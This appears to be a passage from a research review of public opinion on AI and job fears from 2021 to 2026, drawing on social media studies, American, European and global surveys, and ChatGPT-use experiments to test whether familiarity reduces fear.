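A study of generative AI more broadly (programs that produce text, images or code) also found differences between occupations. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) analysed 3.07 million English tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 and identified 30 common occupations from users' profiles. Because people in some occupations tweet more negatively than others on any subject, the researchers compared the tone of each group's tweets about AI with that of its tweets in general.

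Most groups were more positive about generative AI than they usually were. Data scientists and product managers were among the most positive, and illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin. The illustrators objected mainly to companies training image generators on their work without permission, so again the tone doesn't directly measure fear about jobs.

Lawyers were unusually positive about generative AI, although tweets about lawyers in the hashtag study became more negative. The two results are compatible, because the people who doubted that ChatGPT could do legal work may not have been lawyers.

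The researchers also compared tone with occupational exposure, a score for how far AI could affect the tasks in a job. The most exposed workers tended to be the most positive. For chatbots, the correlation between tone and a survey-based exposure score was 0.73, or 0.56 without the illustrators. Across all the tools, a score based on AI patents gave a much weaker correlation of 0.26, which could easily be chance.

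Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that familiarity may ease unnecessary fear. But exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether the worker has tried it. Data scientists may also like AI because it makes their skills more valuable, and a technical writer who knew just as much about AI might not like it.

Another part of the study comes closer to following people over time. The researchers took 100 users from each occupation and examined their tweets with general AI hashtags for 60 days before and after they first mentioned a generative AI tool. More of them tweeted about AI afterwards, but the average tone did not change overall. Tone improved among illustrators, content creators and data scientists, but with 30 occupations to test, one or two such results would be likely by chance alone. Each day's average also includes only the users who tweeted about AI that day, so the mix of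 people could still change.

### Following people after 2023

More recent studies cover longer periods, but those using Reddit mostly track posts rather than people. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 posts from forums about AI, dated October 2022 to December 2025. Among posts about OpenAI and its models, the negative share rose from 27% to 46%. For Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, it fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% two years later.

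Much of this negativity has little to do with fear. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points, largely because users were angry at losing GPT-4o, an older model they knew well and relied on or felt attached to.

People new to the discussion seem to explain one of the biggest shifts. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the number of posts about its models rose from 119 in the weeks before to 2,253 in the weeks after, and the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute much of this to a new audience that wanted to use R1 but kept running into errors and outages. With so many new posts, the average would have changed even if earlier posters had kept the same views.

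Other measures from Reddit changed less. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examined 230,576 posts from 2022 to 2025 and found trust and distrust nearly balanced over time, with trust slightly ahead. Personal experience was the most common reason people gave for trust and for distrust. This study did not follow individuals either.

In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) tracked fixed groups of users on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They identified 349 accounts from lists of people who promote AI and 588 from lists of people who oppose it, and counted their posts about DeepSeek in January and February 2025. Both groups reacted about equally strongly when news of DeepSeek reached the general public on 27 January. The opponents' activity peaked 1.4 days later and then dropped off,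 while the supporters' activity peaked after 2.9 days and declined more slowly.

The study counts posts and doesn't measure attitudes, but it shows how quickly the mix of speakers can change. About 94 opponents and 69 supporters posted about DeepSeek, yet the supporters wrote slightly more posts in total, roughly 350 to 336. In the days after the peak, the discussion would have looked increasingly favourable to AI simply because opponents had moved on to other topics.

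A small survey comes closest to showing how individuals' feelings change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year. Negative attitudes to AI rose slightly between the first two rounds, from 3.45 to 3.54, and then fell. Positive attitudes also fell, from 3.90 to 3.65 between the last two rounds, even as people reported depending on AI more. The survey asked about AI in general, so it can't show whether anyone worried less about their job. But if these people are at all typical, strong feelings of both kinds may fade as using AI becomes a habit.

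## American surveys from 2021 to 2026: concern rose and did not return

Surveys avoid one weakness of the social media studies, because a random sample can include worried people who have stopped posting about AI. Several American pollsters have asked the same questions about AI more than once, and in 2026 nearly all their measures of concern and job fear were at or near their highest levels so far.

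### General concern

Pew Research Center has the longest survey series on AI as a whole, asking people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results since 2021, the latest from 3,488 adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
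| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when concern jumped by 14 points. Since then it has stayed within two points of the 2023 level, and chance alone could produce differences that small. The dip to 50% in 2025 and the return to 52% are therefore weak evidence of any real change. But concern clearly hasn't returned to its 2022 level. By June 2026 Americans had had three and a half years to find out what chatbots could do, and about half were still more concerned than excited.

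The total held steady, but age groups moved in opposite directions. The next table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

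Among people aged 50 to 64, concern does seem to have faded. It fell every year after 2023, by 12 points in all. The share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the shift must have been towards mixed feelings. This drop in concern roughly cancelled out the rise among people under 30.

Fear of job losses across society also rose. In 2024, 64% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and in 2026, 71% did. In both years, only 5% expected more jobs. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, even as their general concern about AI in daily life fell.

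### Workers' fear for their own jobs

Gallup began asking workers about technology and their own jobs in 2017, well before ChatGPT. In telephone polls each August, it asks employed adults whether they are worried about several things happening to them "personally, in the near future". One of these is "that your job will become obsolete because of technology" (Gallup, 2023).

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
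|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 13% | 15% | 17% | 15% | 22% | 20% | 27% |

The 2017 question included the words "obsolete or unnecessary", which if anything should have drawn a few more worried answers. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the latest figure is up seven points in a year.

These samples are small, with 491 workers in 2023 and 507 in the latest poll (Gallup, 2026). Each figure has a margin of error of up to about five points either way, and two figures have to differ by roughly six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rises from 15% to 22% and from 20% to 27% are just large enough. The dip from 22% to 20% is much too small, so it is hard to say that concern faded.

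Because the question doesn't mention AI, a warehouse worker's worry about robots also counts. Gallup asks workers a much broader question about how likely they are to lose their job within five years to AI, automation or other new technology. According to LatestLY (2026), 18% thought this likely in February 2026, up from 15% in 2025. Sanders (2026), covering the same survey for the Associated Press, reports that frequent use of AI at work had also increased.

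Gallup's August polls also recorded a job fear that faded. Worry about being laid off rose from 15% in 2008 to 31% in 2009, during the financial crisis. It stayed at 26% or more for four years, then dropped from 29% in 2013 to 19% in 2014. It reached 27% in the first summer of the pandemic and was back to 18% a year later. Worry probably eased both times because the danger had receded, not because people learned it had never been serious. Still, these polls can detect fading, which can take five years. Fear of obsolescence had gone up again three years after its jump in 2023.

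### The easing of 2023 to 2025

The best American evidence for fading comes from Bentley University and Gallup, which survey adults online every spring. They ask whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, whether AI does more harm than good, and what it will do to the total number of American jobs over the next 10 years. The samples have ranged from 3,007 people (Bentley-Gallup, 2025) to 5,835 (Bentley-Gallup, 2024), with 3,270 in the latest round, held from 4 to 11 May (Gallup, 2026).

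| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

In 2025, Americans seemed to be getting used to AI. Trust had risen by 10 points in two years, and the share with no trust at all had fallen from 38% to 28%. Stephanie Marken of Gallup had said in 2024 that concerns about harm were decreasing as Americans became more familiar with AI.

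But the measures improved at different times. Belief in harm fell by nine points between 2023 and 2024, while trust hardly changed. The next year, trust rose by eight points and belief in harm stayed flat. If growing familiarity were calming people generally, both should probably have improved in both years. The share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs barely changed in either year, and was still nearly three in four at the most hopeful point of the series.

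Trust in businesses' use of AI may also have risen partly because Americans came to think better of business in general. The share who thought businesses had a positive impact on people's lives rose from 55% in 2022 to 65% in 2025, then fell to 61% in 2026. Trust in businesses' use of AI followed a similar path and also fell four points in the last year. People who think better of companies may trust them more with AI without having learned anything about it.

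In 2026 all three measures got worse. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes the fall in trust as the end of two years of gradual improvement. Trust was still higher than in 2023. Belief in harm rose almost back to its 2023 level, and fear of job loss across society reached the highest level in the series.

The reversal is a problem for the familiarity hypothesis, because people said they knew more about AI. The share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, with increases in every age group. Over the same two years, belief in harm rose by eight points. The link with knowledge had also been weaker than it looked in 2024. Among the people who knew most about AI, 22% thought it did more good than harm, compared with 13% of all adults in Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, but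 31% of both groups thought it did more harm than good.

People had also come to rate AI's abilities more highly. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said it performs worse than a person fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. People who find that AI does some things about as well as a person might reasonably expect fewer jobs, whereas those who predict that fear will fade often assume that people will discover AI's limits. Gallup hasn't published figures showing whether the people who changed their minds about AI's abilities also became more pessimistic about jobs, so this explanation is a guess.

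### More use and more worry

Quinnipiac's two most recent polls on AI are only 11 months apart, but most of the answers below changed by nine points or more.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
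| Societal job fear: expect fewer job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Personal job fear: concerned AI may make own job obsolete (employed adults) | 21% | 30% |

AI use and worry rose together, but this doesn't show that using AI made people worried, since each poll had different respondents. The share of people who had never used AI fell by six points, so those who started during the year can account for only about six points of any rise in worry. Fear of job losses across society rose by 14 points, so most of that increase must have come from people who were already using AI in 2025 or still weren't using it in 2026.

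Some of the change may have come from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good in their daily life fell from 18% in 2025 to 11% in 2026. The share who said "more good" also fell, from 38% to 34%. It should have grown if the people without an opinion had mostly been waiting to be reassured.

Workers' concern about their own jobs also rose, but from a much lower base and by fewer percentage points. In 2026, 48% of employed adults were still not concerned at all about their own job, down from 56%. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

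Polls by Reuters and Ipsos found a smaller change in general worry over a longer period. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68% in 2023. The 2026 poll had 4,531 respondents and a margin of error of two percentage points.

In that poll, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The question falls somewhere between personal and societal job fear, since a retired teacher might say yes because of her son's accounting job. The gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 30% is also less surprising than it looks. If 30% of workers fear for their own job, and partners' fears are independent, then 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of working couples include at least one worried person. Reuters gives no earlier figure for the household question,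 so the poll can't show a trend.

In the same poll, half of college graduates said they used AI regularly, compared with 34% of other adults, but the two groups were about equally likely to worry about a job in their household. This is only a rough test of whether familiarity reduces worry, because the two groups do different work. Graduates might have had jobs that were more at risk to begin with, and greater use of AI might have reduced their worry.

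### Young adults

Pew found that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. They had been the least worried age group by a wide margin, and now they are about as worried as other age groups. Only 11% are more excited than concerned, down from 25% in 2021.

Bentley and Gallup found much the same. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Concern eased in those years mostly among people over 30, and by 2025 it was already rising again among the young. The share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI then fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

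Every year some people in this group turn 30 and others turn 18, but that composition effect can't plausibly explain a rise this fast. Between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, about two of the group's twelve birth years were replaced, or one-sixth. Suppose everyone who stayed in the group kept the same view, and the people who left were typical. Then 39% of the remaining five-sixths would still be concerned, which is 32.5% of the whole group. Even if every single newcomer were concerned, the total would be:

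32.5% + 16.7% = 49.2%

Pew found 55%. Figures for one age group can be off by several points, but it is very unlikely that every new member of the group was concerned, so many young adults must have become more worried over the previous two years.

Young adults' views on jobs in general changed quickly too. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys it rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

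Polls differ on whether young Americans are now more pessimistic than older ones. Quinnipiac found that Generation Z, born from 1997 to 2008, was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities. CBS News (2026), which polled 2,064 adults with YouGov in May, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that this might be because they are more familiar with AI. That explanation is less convincing because young people's expectations have been getting worse in the other polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Generation Z said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 29% of baby boomers. Triantoro said that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions".

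Younger workers are also more afraid for their own jobs. In Gallup's August 2026 poll, fear of obsolescence was 34% among people aged 18 to 44 and 19% among those aged 45 and over, according to *超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Some of that gap may exist because older workers expect to retire sooner and don't need their jobs to last as long.

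### Why concern jumped in 2023

In Axios' *New office lingo* (2023), Lydia Saad of Gallup calls the introduction of ChatGPT the likely catalyst for workers' growing worry about technology. Her explanation fits both the timing and the kind of worker who became worried. Between 2021 and 2023, fear of obsolescence rose from 8% to 20% among college-educated workers, but only from 22% to 24% among the rest. Earlier talk of automation had largely been about machines replacing manual work, but ChatGPT could write reports and computer code, which made it a new sort of threat to people with degrees.

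A weaker job market is a poor explanation for the jump, because it should have raised workers' other job fears as well. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) reports that fear of technology rose by seven points while other job concerns were stable. Worry about layoffs went from 18% to 20%, and worry about pay cuts from 23% to 24%.

Pew's questions about the economy are consistent with this. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that 29% of adults in October 2022 and 27% in April 2023 were very concerned about people being unable to find work. Americans' views of the economy were poor in both months but did not worsen, with 17% rating conditions as excellent or good in October 2022 and 19% in April 2023.

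Separating the effect of ChatGPT itself from the effect of the publicity around it is much harder, because the chatbot and the news stories about it spread over the same months. A pollster would have needed to follow users and non-users, or people who did and didn't see the coverage, from before the release until well after it, and none of these polls did that. An accountant who became worried after watching ChatGPT explain a tax rule would give Gallup the same answer as one who became worried after reading that it could.

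### Why job fear rose again

In the later rise, unlike the earlier one, fear for jobs grew more than general concern did, and the increase was not confined to graduates. A Malaysian news report on Gallup's 2026 poll, Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), says worry increased among workers with and without a degree.

This time, a weaker job market could well explain the rise in concern. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, 48% of adults were very concerned about people being unable to find work, the most since Pew started asking. Layoffs were rare, but so was hiring. Americans put their chance of finding a new job within three months of losing one at only 46%. The same risk of being replaced by AI is more frightening when another job would be harder to find.

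The timing doesn't fit very well, though. Pew's measure of concern about finding work rose most during 2024, from 31% in January to 40% in September. General concern about AI was steady that year, and belief that AI does more harm than good had just fallen. From April 2025 to July 2026, Pew's measure rose only three points, from 41% to 44%, while fear about jobs across society rose six points in the Bentley-Gallup surveys and 14 in Quinnipiac's.

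Party differences also help separate worry about AI from general gloom about the economy. In July 2026, 57% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans were very concerned about people being unable to find work, a gap of 28 points. That gap was small at the start of 2024 and widened after Donald Trump returned to office. On the role of AI in the economy, the figures were 53% and 45%, a gap of eight points. If worry about AI were mainly general gloom about the economy, Republicans should have been much less worried about AI than Democrats. The Reuters/Ipsos question about jobs in the household had a gap of 14 points, 61% to 47%, which is half the gap on finding work.

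Layoffs that employers blame on AI are another possible cause. A few weeks before the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the software company Intuit told staff it would cut 17% of its workforce, partly to concentrate on AI. But few workers seem to have experienced such a layoff. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports a Gallup poll in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason.

Many more people believe they know of a case. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions an August 2026 survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Both results could be accurate, since one laid-off worker has many friends, and people often have to guess why a job disappeared. Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, told Reuters she suspected AI had played a part in the loss of her work writing letters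 to government officials. A suspicion like that is enough to make her and her friends more worried, even if it is wrong.

Warnings from the heads of AI companies may have added to the fear, but no pollster in these series asked people whether they had heard any. The CBS News poll did find that large majorities thought AI developers were encouraging the use of AI to replace human workers. People who believe that might take an executive's warning about job losses as a statement of what the company intends to do.

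The polls can't separate the effect of these warnings from that of layoff announcements or general news coverage, because they often appear in the same articles. Quinnipiac's results suggest that concern rose mostly for reasons outside people's daily lives. In March 2026, 50% said AI had some or a lot of impact on their day-to-day life, about the same as 11 months earlier, even though a much larger share now expected fewer jobs.

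## Surveys in other countries

European surveys on automation go back to 2012, five years further than Gallup's question about technology and jobs, and they give the familiarity hypothesis some support. The share of Europeans who say that robots and AI steal people's jobs was lower in 2024 than in 2017. But in the years before that fall, robots spread and fear of job loss stayed level, and Europeans also came to think worse of digital technology in other ways.

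### Europeans on robots and jobs, 2012 to 2024

The figures come from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys. Each survey uses a new sample of roughly 27,000 people across the EU. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) gives the results for 2012 and 2014. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) gives the results of the latest survey, from April and May 2024, and the March 2017 results it compares them with.

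| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the questions were about | Robots | Robots | Robots and AI | Robots and AI |
| Agree that they steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Agree that more jobs will disappear than new ones appear | – | – | 74% | 66% |
| Favourable view | 70% | 64% | 61% | 62% (in the workplace) |

The Commission added "artificial intelligence" to the questions in 2017, so the small rise in job fear since 2014 may only reflect the new wording. In 2024 it changed the question about favourable views again, to ask about the workplace. The safest comparisons are therefore 2012 with 2014 and, for jobs, 2017 with 2024.

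Between 2012 and 2014 the share of Europeans who had ever used a robot rose from about one in eight to one in seven. Job fear didn't move, and favourable views fell by six points. Yet people who had used a robot were much more favourable than people who hadn't, by 82% to 60%. Even if using a robot caused that whole gap of 22 points, the new users would have raised the overall share by very little:

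(1/7 − 1/8) × 22 = 0.4 points

So opinion must have worsened mainly for reasons other than the use of robots. Use and opinion did not consistently move together in individual countries either. The share who had used a robot rose by seven points in both the Czech Republic and Luxembourg, but comfort with having one as an assistant at work fell by eight points among Czechs and rose by 12 among Luxembourgers.

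As in the United States, many more people feared for jobs in general than felt personally exposed. *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics* (Juretzki) reports that only a little over a third of respondents in the 2014 wave thought robots could do even part of their own job in the future.

Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed all 80,396 interviews from the first three waves in the 27 countries that took part each time. On a scale from 0 to 9, Europeans' average comfort with a robot assisting them at work was 5.09 in 2012, 5.00 in 2014 and 4.17 in 2017. Over the same five years, their comfort with a robot operating on them rose slightly, from 2.90 to 3.19. Comfort fell most steeply for robots at work, where they might compete with people.

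Gnambs and Appel suspect that news stories about machines replacing workers contributed to this. They also suggest that familiarity might increase fear, at least for a while, because people think mostly about a technology's benefits when it is remote and mostly about its dangers as it gets closer. They still expect people to like robots more once they have tried useful ones.

### The fall in job fear after 2017

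The later fall in job fear is too large and widespread to be chance. Agreement that robots and AI steal jobs dropped in 24 of the 27 member states, by 18 points in Germany, 17 in Malta and 16 in Spain. It rose in Sweden (by five points), Belgium and Slovakia. The UK had left the EU by 2024, which changed who counted towards the average but can't explain falls within so many countries.

People may have learned from experience, since by 2024 Europeans had heard for many years that robots would take their jobs, and most were still working. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, found in a policy brief that industries that adopted robots had kept their share of employment better than others. Few respondents will have read the brief, but some will have seen robots introduced at work without anybody losing a job. Unemployment in the EU was also lower in 2024 than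 in 2017, which could have made people less worried about any threat to jobs. Eurobarometer can't separate these explanations.

Whatever the reason, people did not simply grow fonder of the technology. The share who thought the latest digital technologies had a positive impact on the economy fell by 13 points between 2017 and 2024, to 62%. For society it fell by eight points, to 56%, and for people's own quality of life by five, to 62%. Slovaks became more favourable to robots and AI at work by 10 points, the largest rise in the EU, and also slightly more likely to say that they steal jobs. In Spain, favourable views stayed where they were while job fear fell by 16 points. (The changed question about favourable views makes those two comparisons a little rough.)

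The waves are also seven years apart, so they can't show how job fear changed when ChatGPT appeared. It could have fallen to 60% by 2022 and then climbed back to 66%, and the table would look the same. The latest interviews took place in spring 2024, before the recent rise in American job fear, which started from a similar level in Pew's surveys.

Europeans may have had more to worry about since then. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* describes a European Central Bank survey from June 2026 in which people were more likely to expect AI to raise their risk of losing a job over the next year than to raise their household's income or improve their job opportunities. The law firm Littler surveyed nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe, and 28% reported job cuts linked to actual or expected use of AI, up from 13% in 2025. The Greek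 news site iefimerida reports that respondents to the central bank's survey now predict that 46% of workers in their industry will use AI in five years, compared with a prediction of 34% a year earlier.

### Nervousness around the world

The polling company Ipsos runs the broadest annual survey of feelings about AI. Its AI Monitor asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous and, in a separate statement, excited. Neither statement mentions jobs or security, and Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't either.

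The trend also resembles Pew's. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which it attributes to ChatGPT, and little change since. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that an average of 53% were nervous and 52% excited in 2025. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that nervousness had risen to 52% by 2025.

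Average nervousness was 50% in 2026, down from 53%, but the survey covered 32 countries instead of 30. If the original 30 all stayed in and their results hadn't changed, the two new countries would have had to average about 5% to produce that drop, or at most about 20% allowing for rounding. Nervousness therefore probably fell slightly in at least some of the original countries, but not enough to reverse the jump three years earlier.

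The worldwide average hides large differences between countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons are nervous about AI in 2026 and only 29% are excited. Elsewhere the two percentages are closer, and Ipsos notes that the same people often feel both.

### Britain's tracker

The British government has surveyed attitudes to data and AI since late 2021. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The tide is changing* (2023) says the method stayed the same over the first three waves. This makes it possible to compare attitudes shortly before ChatGPT's release, in the second wave (June and July 2022), with those after it, in the third (August 2023). More than 4,000 adults took part online in each.

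The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that awareness and knowledge of AI had both increased by the third wave. According to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*, 54% of people in that wave felt able to give a partial explanation of AI and another 12% a detailed one. Yet 25% expected its effect on society to be negative and only 14% expected it to be positive, while 58% were neutral. If the neutral respondents became favourable as they learned more, that would support the familiarity hypothesis.

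The fourth wave, in 2024, gives little sign that fears had faded. Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, quotes the government's conclusion that "despite universal awareness" of AI, public perceptions were "dominated by concerns". However, people can be aware that AI exists and still know very little about it.

Attitudes to data improved more. *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*, from the centre, by then renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, reports growing trust and more optimism about how organisations handle data, although worries about fair and responsible use remained. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports a similar change in the EU, where 51% of people in early 2026 thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44% a year before. Most users of generative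 AI had increased their use over that year. But 39% gave privacy or data protection as a barrier to using it more, and people who trust the legal protections may still fear that their data will be stolen.

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten people in Britain expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. It does not report how that share has changed over time.

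### Do countries that use AI more fear it less?

Commentators often say that people in China and India use AI more than people in the West and seem less afraid of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds a similar divide in optimism, with Southeast Asian countries consistently the most hopeful and North America and Europe more sceptical. The difference may well be real, but it can't show that using AI reduces fear, which is what some commentators conclude.

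A pattern between countries can be the reverse of the pattern between people. For example, a country with more AI users could be less afraid overall than a country with fewer, even if users in both countries are more afraid than non-users.

| | Share who use AI | Users who are afraid | Non-users who are afraid | Everyone who is afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 33% | 23% | 30% |
| Country B | 40% | 66% | 56% | 60% |

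One country can have more AI users and half as much fear of AI as another country, even if users in both are more afraid than non-users. This can happen when something else about the first country makes everyone there less afraid. Gnambs and Appel found a similar mismatch with age. European countries with more people over 65 were more favourable to robots, but older individuals were, if anything, slightly less favourable than younger ones. Countries with older populations may welcome robots because they are short of young workers.

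The samples also differ. Ipsos does most of its interviews online, and in countries such as China and India its respondents are more urban, better educated and better off than the population as a whole. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 71% of Europeans who had stayed in education until at least 20 were favourable to robots and AI at work, compared with 42% of those who had left by 15. The most educated group was also about 10 points less likely than the rest to agree that these technologies steal jobs. A survey that mostly reaches graduates in big cities will therefore tend to overstate a country's enthusiasm for AI.

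Ipsos found in 2025 that excitement about AI seemed tied to a country's economic outlook, which makes sense, because workers who expect plenty of new jobs have less to fear from losing their old ones. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. Fast growth and trusted institutions could both encourage people to use AI and make them less afraid of it, even if using it has no effect on fear.

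People in different countries also answer survey questions differently. Where respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, both nervousness and excitement will look high. Elsewhere, many people avoid taking sides. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. But in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Suppose one country splits 50% harm, 30% benefit and 20% undecided, and another splits 35%, 21% and 44%. In both countries, five in eight of the people with an opinion say "harm", even though the first looks far more hostile to AI.

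Comparing each country with its own past avoids much of this, since a country's answering habits and sample biases change slowly. Eurobarometer data allow a rough version of this comparison, using people's confidence in their digital skills as a proxy for familiarity. In 2024, the differences between countries seemed to fit the familiarity hypothesis well. The Danes, Dutch and Finns were among the most confident in their skills and the least likely to say that robots and AI steal jobs, at 45%, 41% and 47%. Greeks and Portuguese were among the least confident, and 79% and 78% of them agreed.

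The changes since 2017 fit the hypothesis much less well, though Malta and Sweden are consistent with it. In Malta, the share of workers who felt skilled enough for their job rose by 16 points and job fear fell by 17. In Sweden, confidence fell by six points and job fear rose by five. But confidence also fell in Hungary (by 11 points), Romania, Italy and the Netherlands, and job fear fell in all four. Across the EU, workers' confidence in their skills fell by seven points and job fear fell by six over the same period.

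## Experiments that let people use ChatGPT

In a use experiment, researchers randomly choose who uses an AI tool to measure how using it affects people's attitudes. In two experiments from 2023, researchers had people use ChatGPT for work tasks and then asked them about jobs. In Britain, people came to like AI more, but their fear for their own jobs did not change on average. In the United States, worry and excitement both rose, but both effects were gone two weeks later.

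### Three tasks with or without ChatGPT

In *Rage against the machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) report an experiment run from 19 to 28 July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved an email about an imaginary workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the other 537 not to. Participants earned twice the survey company's normal rate, and the top tenth of each group received a bonus.

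The researchers then asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely two events were in the next five years. The first was "My job will be replaced by an artificial intelligence, algorithm, computer software, or robot." The second was losing their job because they weren't good enough with new technologies, or losing it to someone with better technological skills. The researchers counted the share who thought each event likely.

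*Rage Against the Machine* (2024), the working-paper version, reports that using ChatGPT had no clear average effect on either answer. But users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both to people like them and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses. Before collecting data, the researchers had wrongly predicted that users would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

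The experiment could easily have missed a small effect on job fear, such as a rise from 10% to 13%. If about 10% of each group feared for their jobs, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 3.6 percentage points between groups of this size.

### Opposite changes behind the average

Answers to the question about technological skills changed in opposite directions, which the average does not show. The table gives the share who thought they were likely to lose their job for this reason.

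| | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| No degree | 6% | 14% |
| Degree | 11% | 8% |

Among people without degrees, fear more than doubled, while among women it fell by almost half. If three in ten participants had no degree, for example, the changes by education would almost cancel out:

0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 points

The increase among people without degrees was statistically significant, unlike the decrease among graduates. But each percentage probably represents a few dozen worried people at most. The researchers also compared age groups and occupations, so one or two striking differences could be due to chance. They found no such differences by sex or education on the question about being replaced by technology itself.

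If the differences are real, they may reflect what people learned about themselves. Someone who struggles to get a good answer out of ChatGPT might conclude that a more skilful colleague now has an advantage, while someone who finds it easy might stop worrying. Early studies mostly found that AI narrows performance gaps between people in the same occupation. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) point out in *No Great Equalizer* that these studies left open whether AI also narrows gaps across the whole labour market, which matters to workers without degrees who compete with graduates.

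### Did ChatGPT seem useful or weak?

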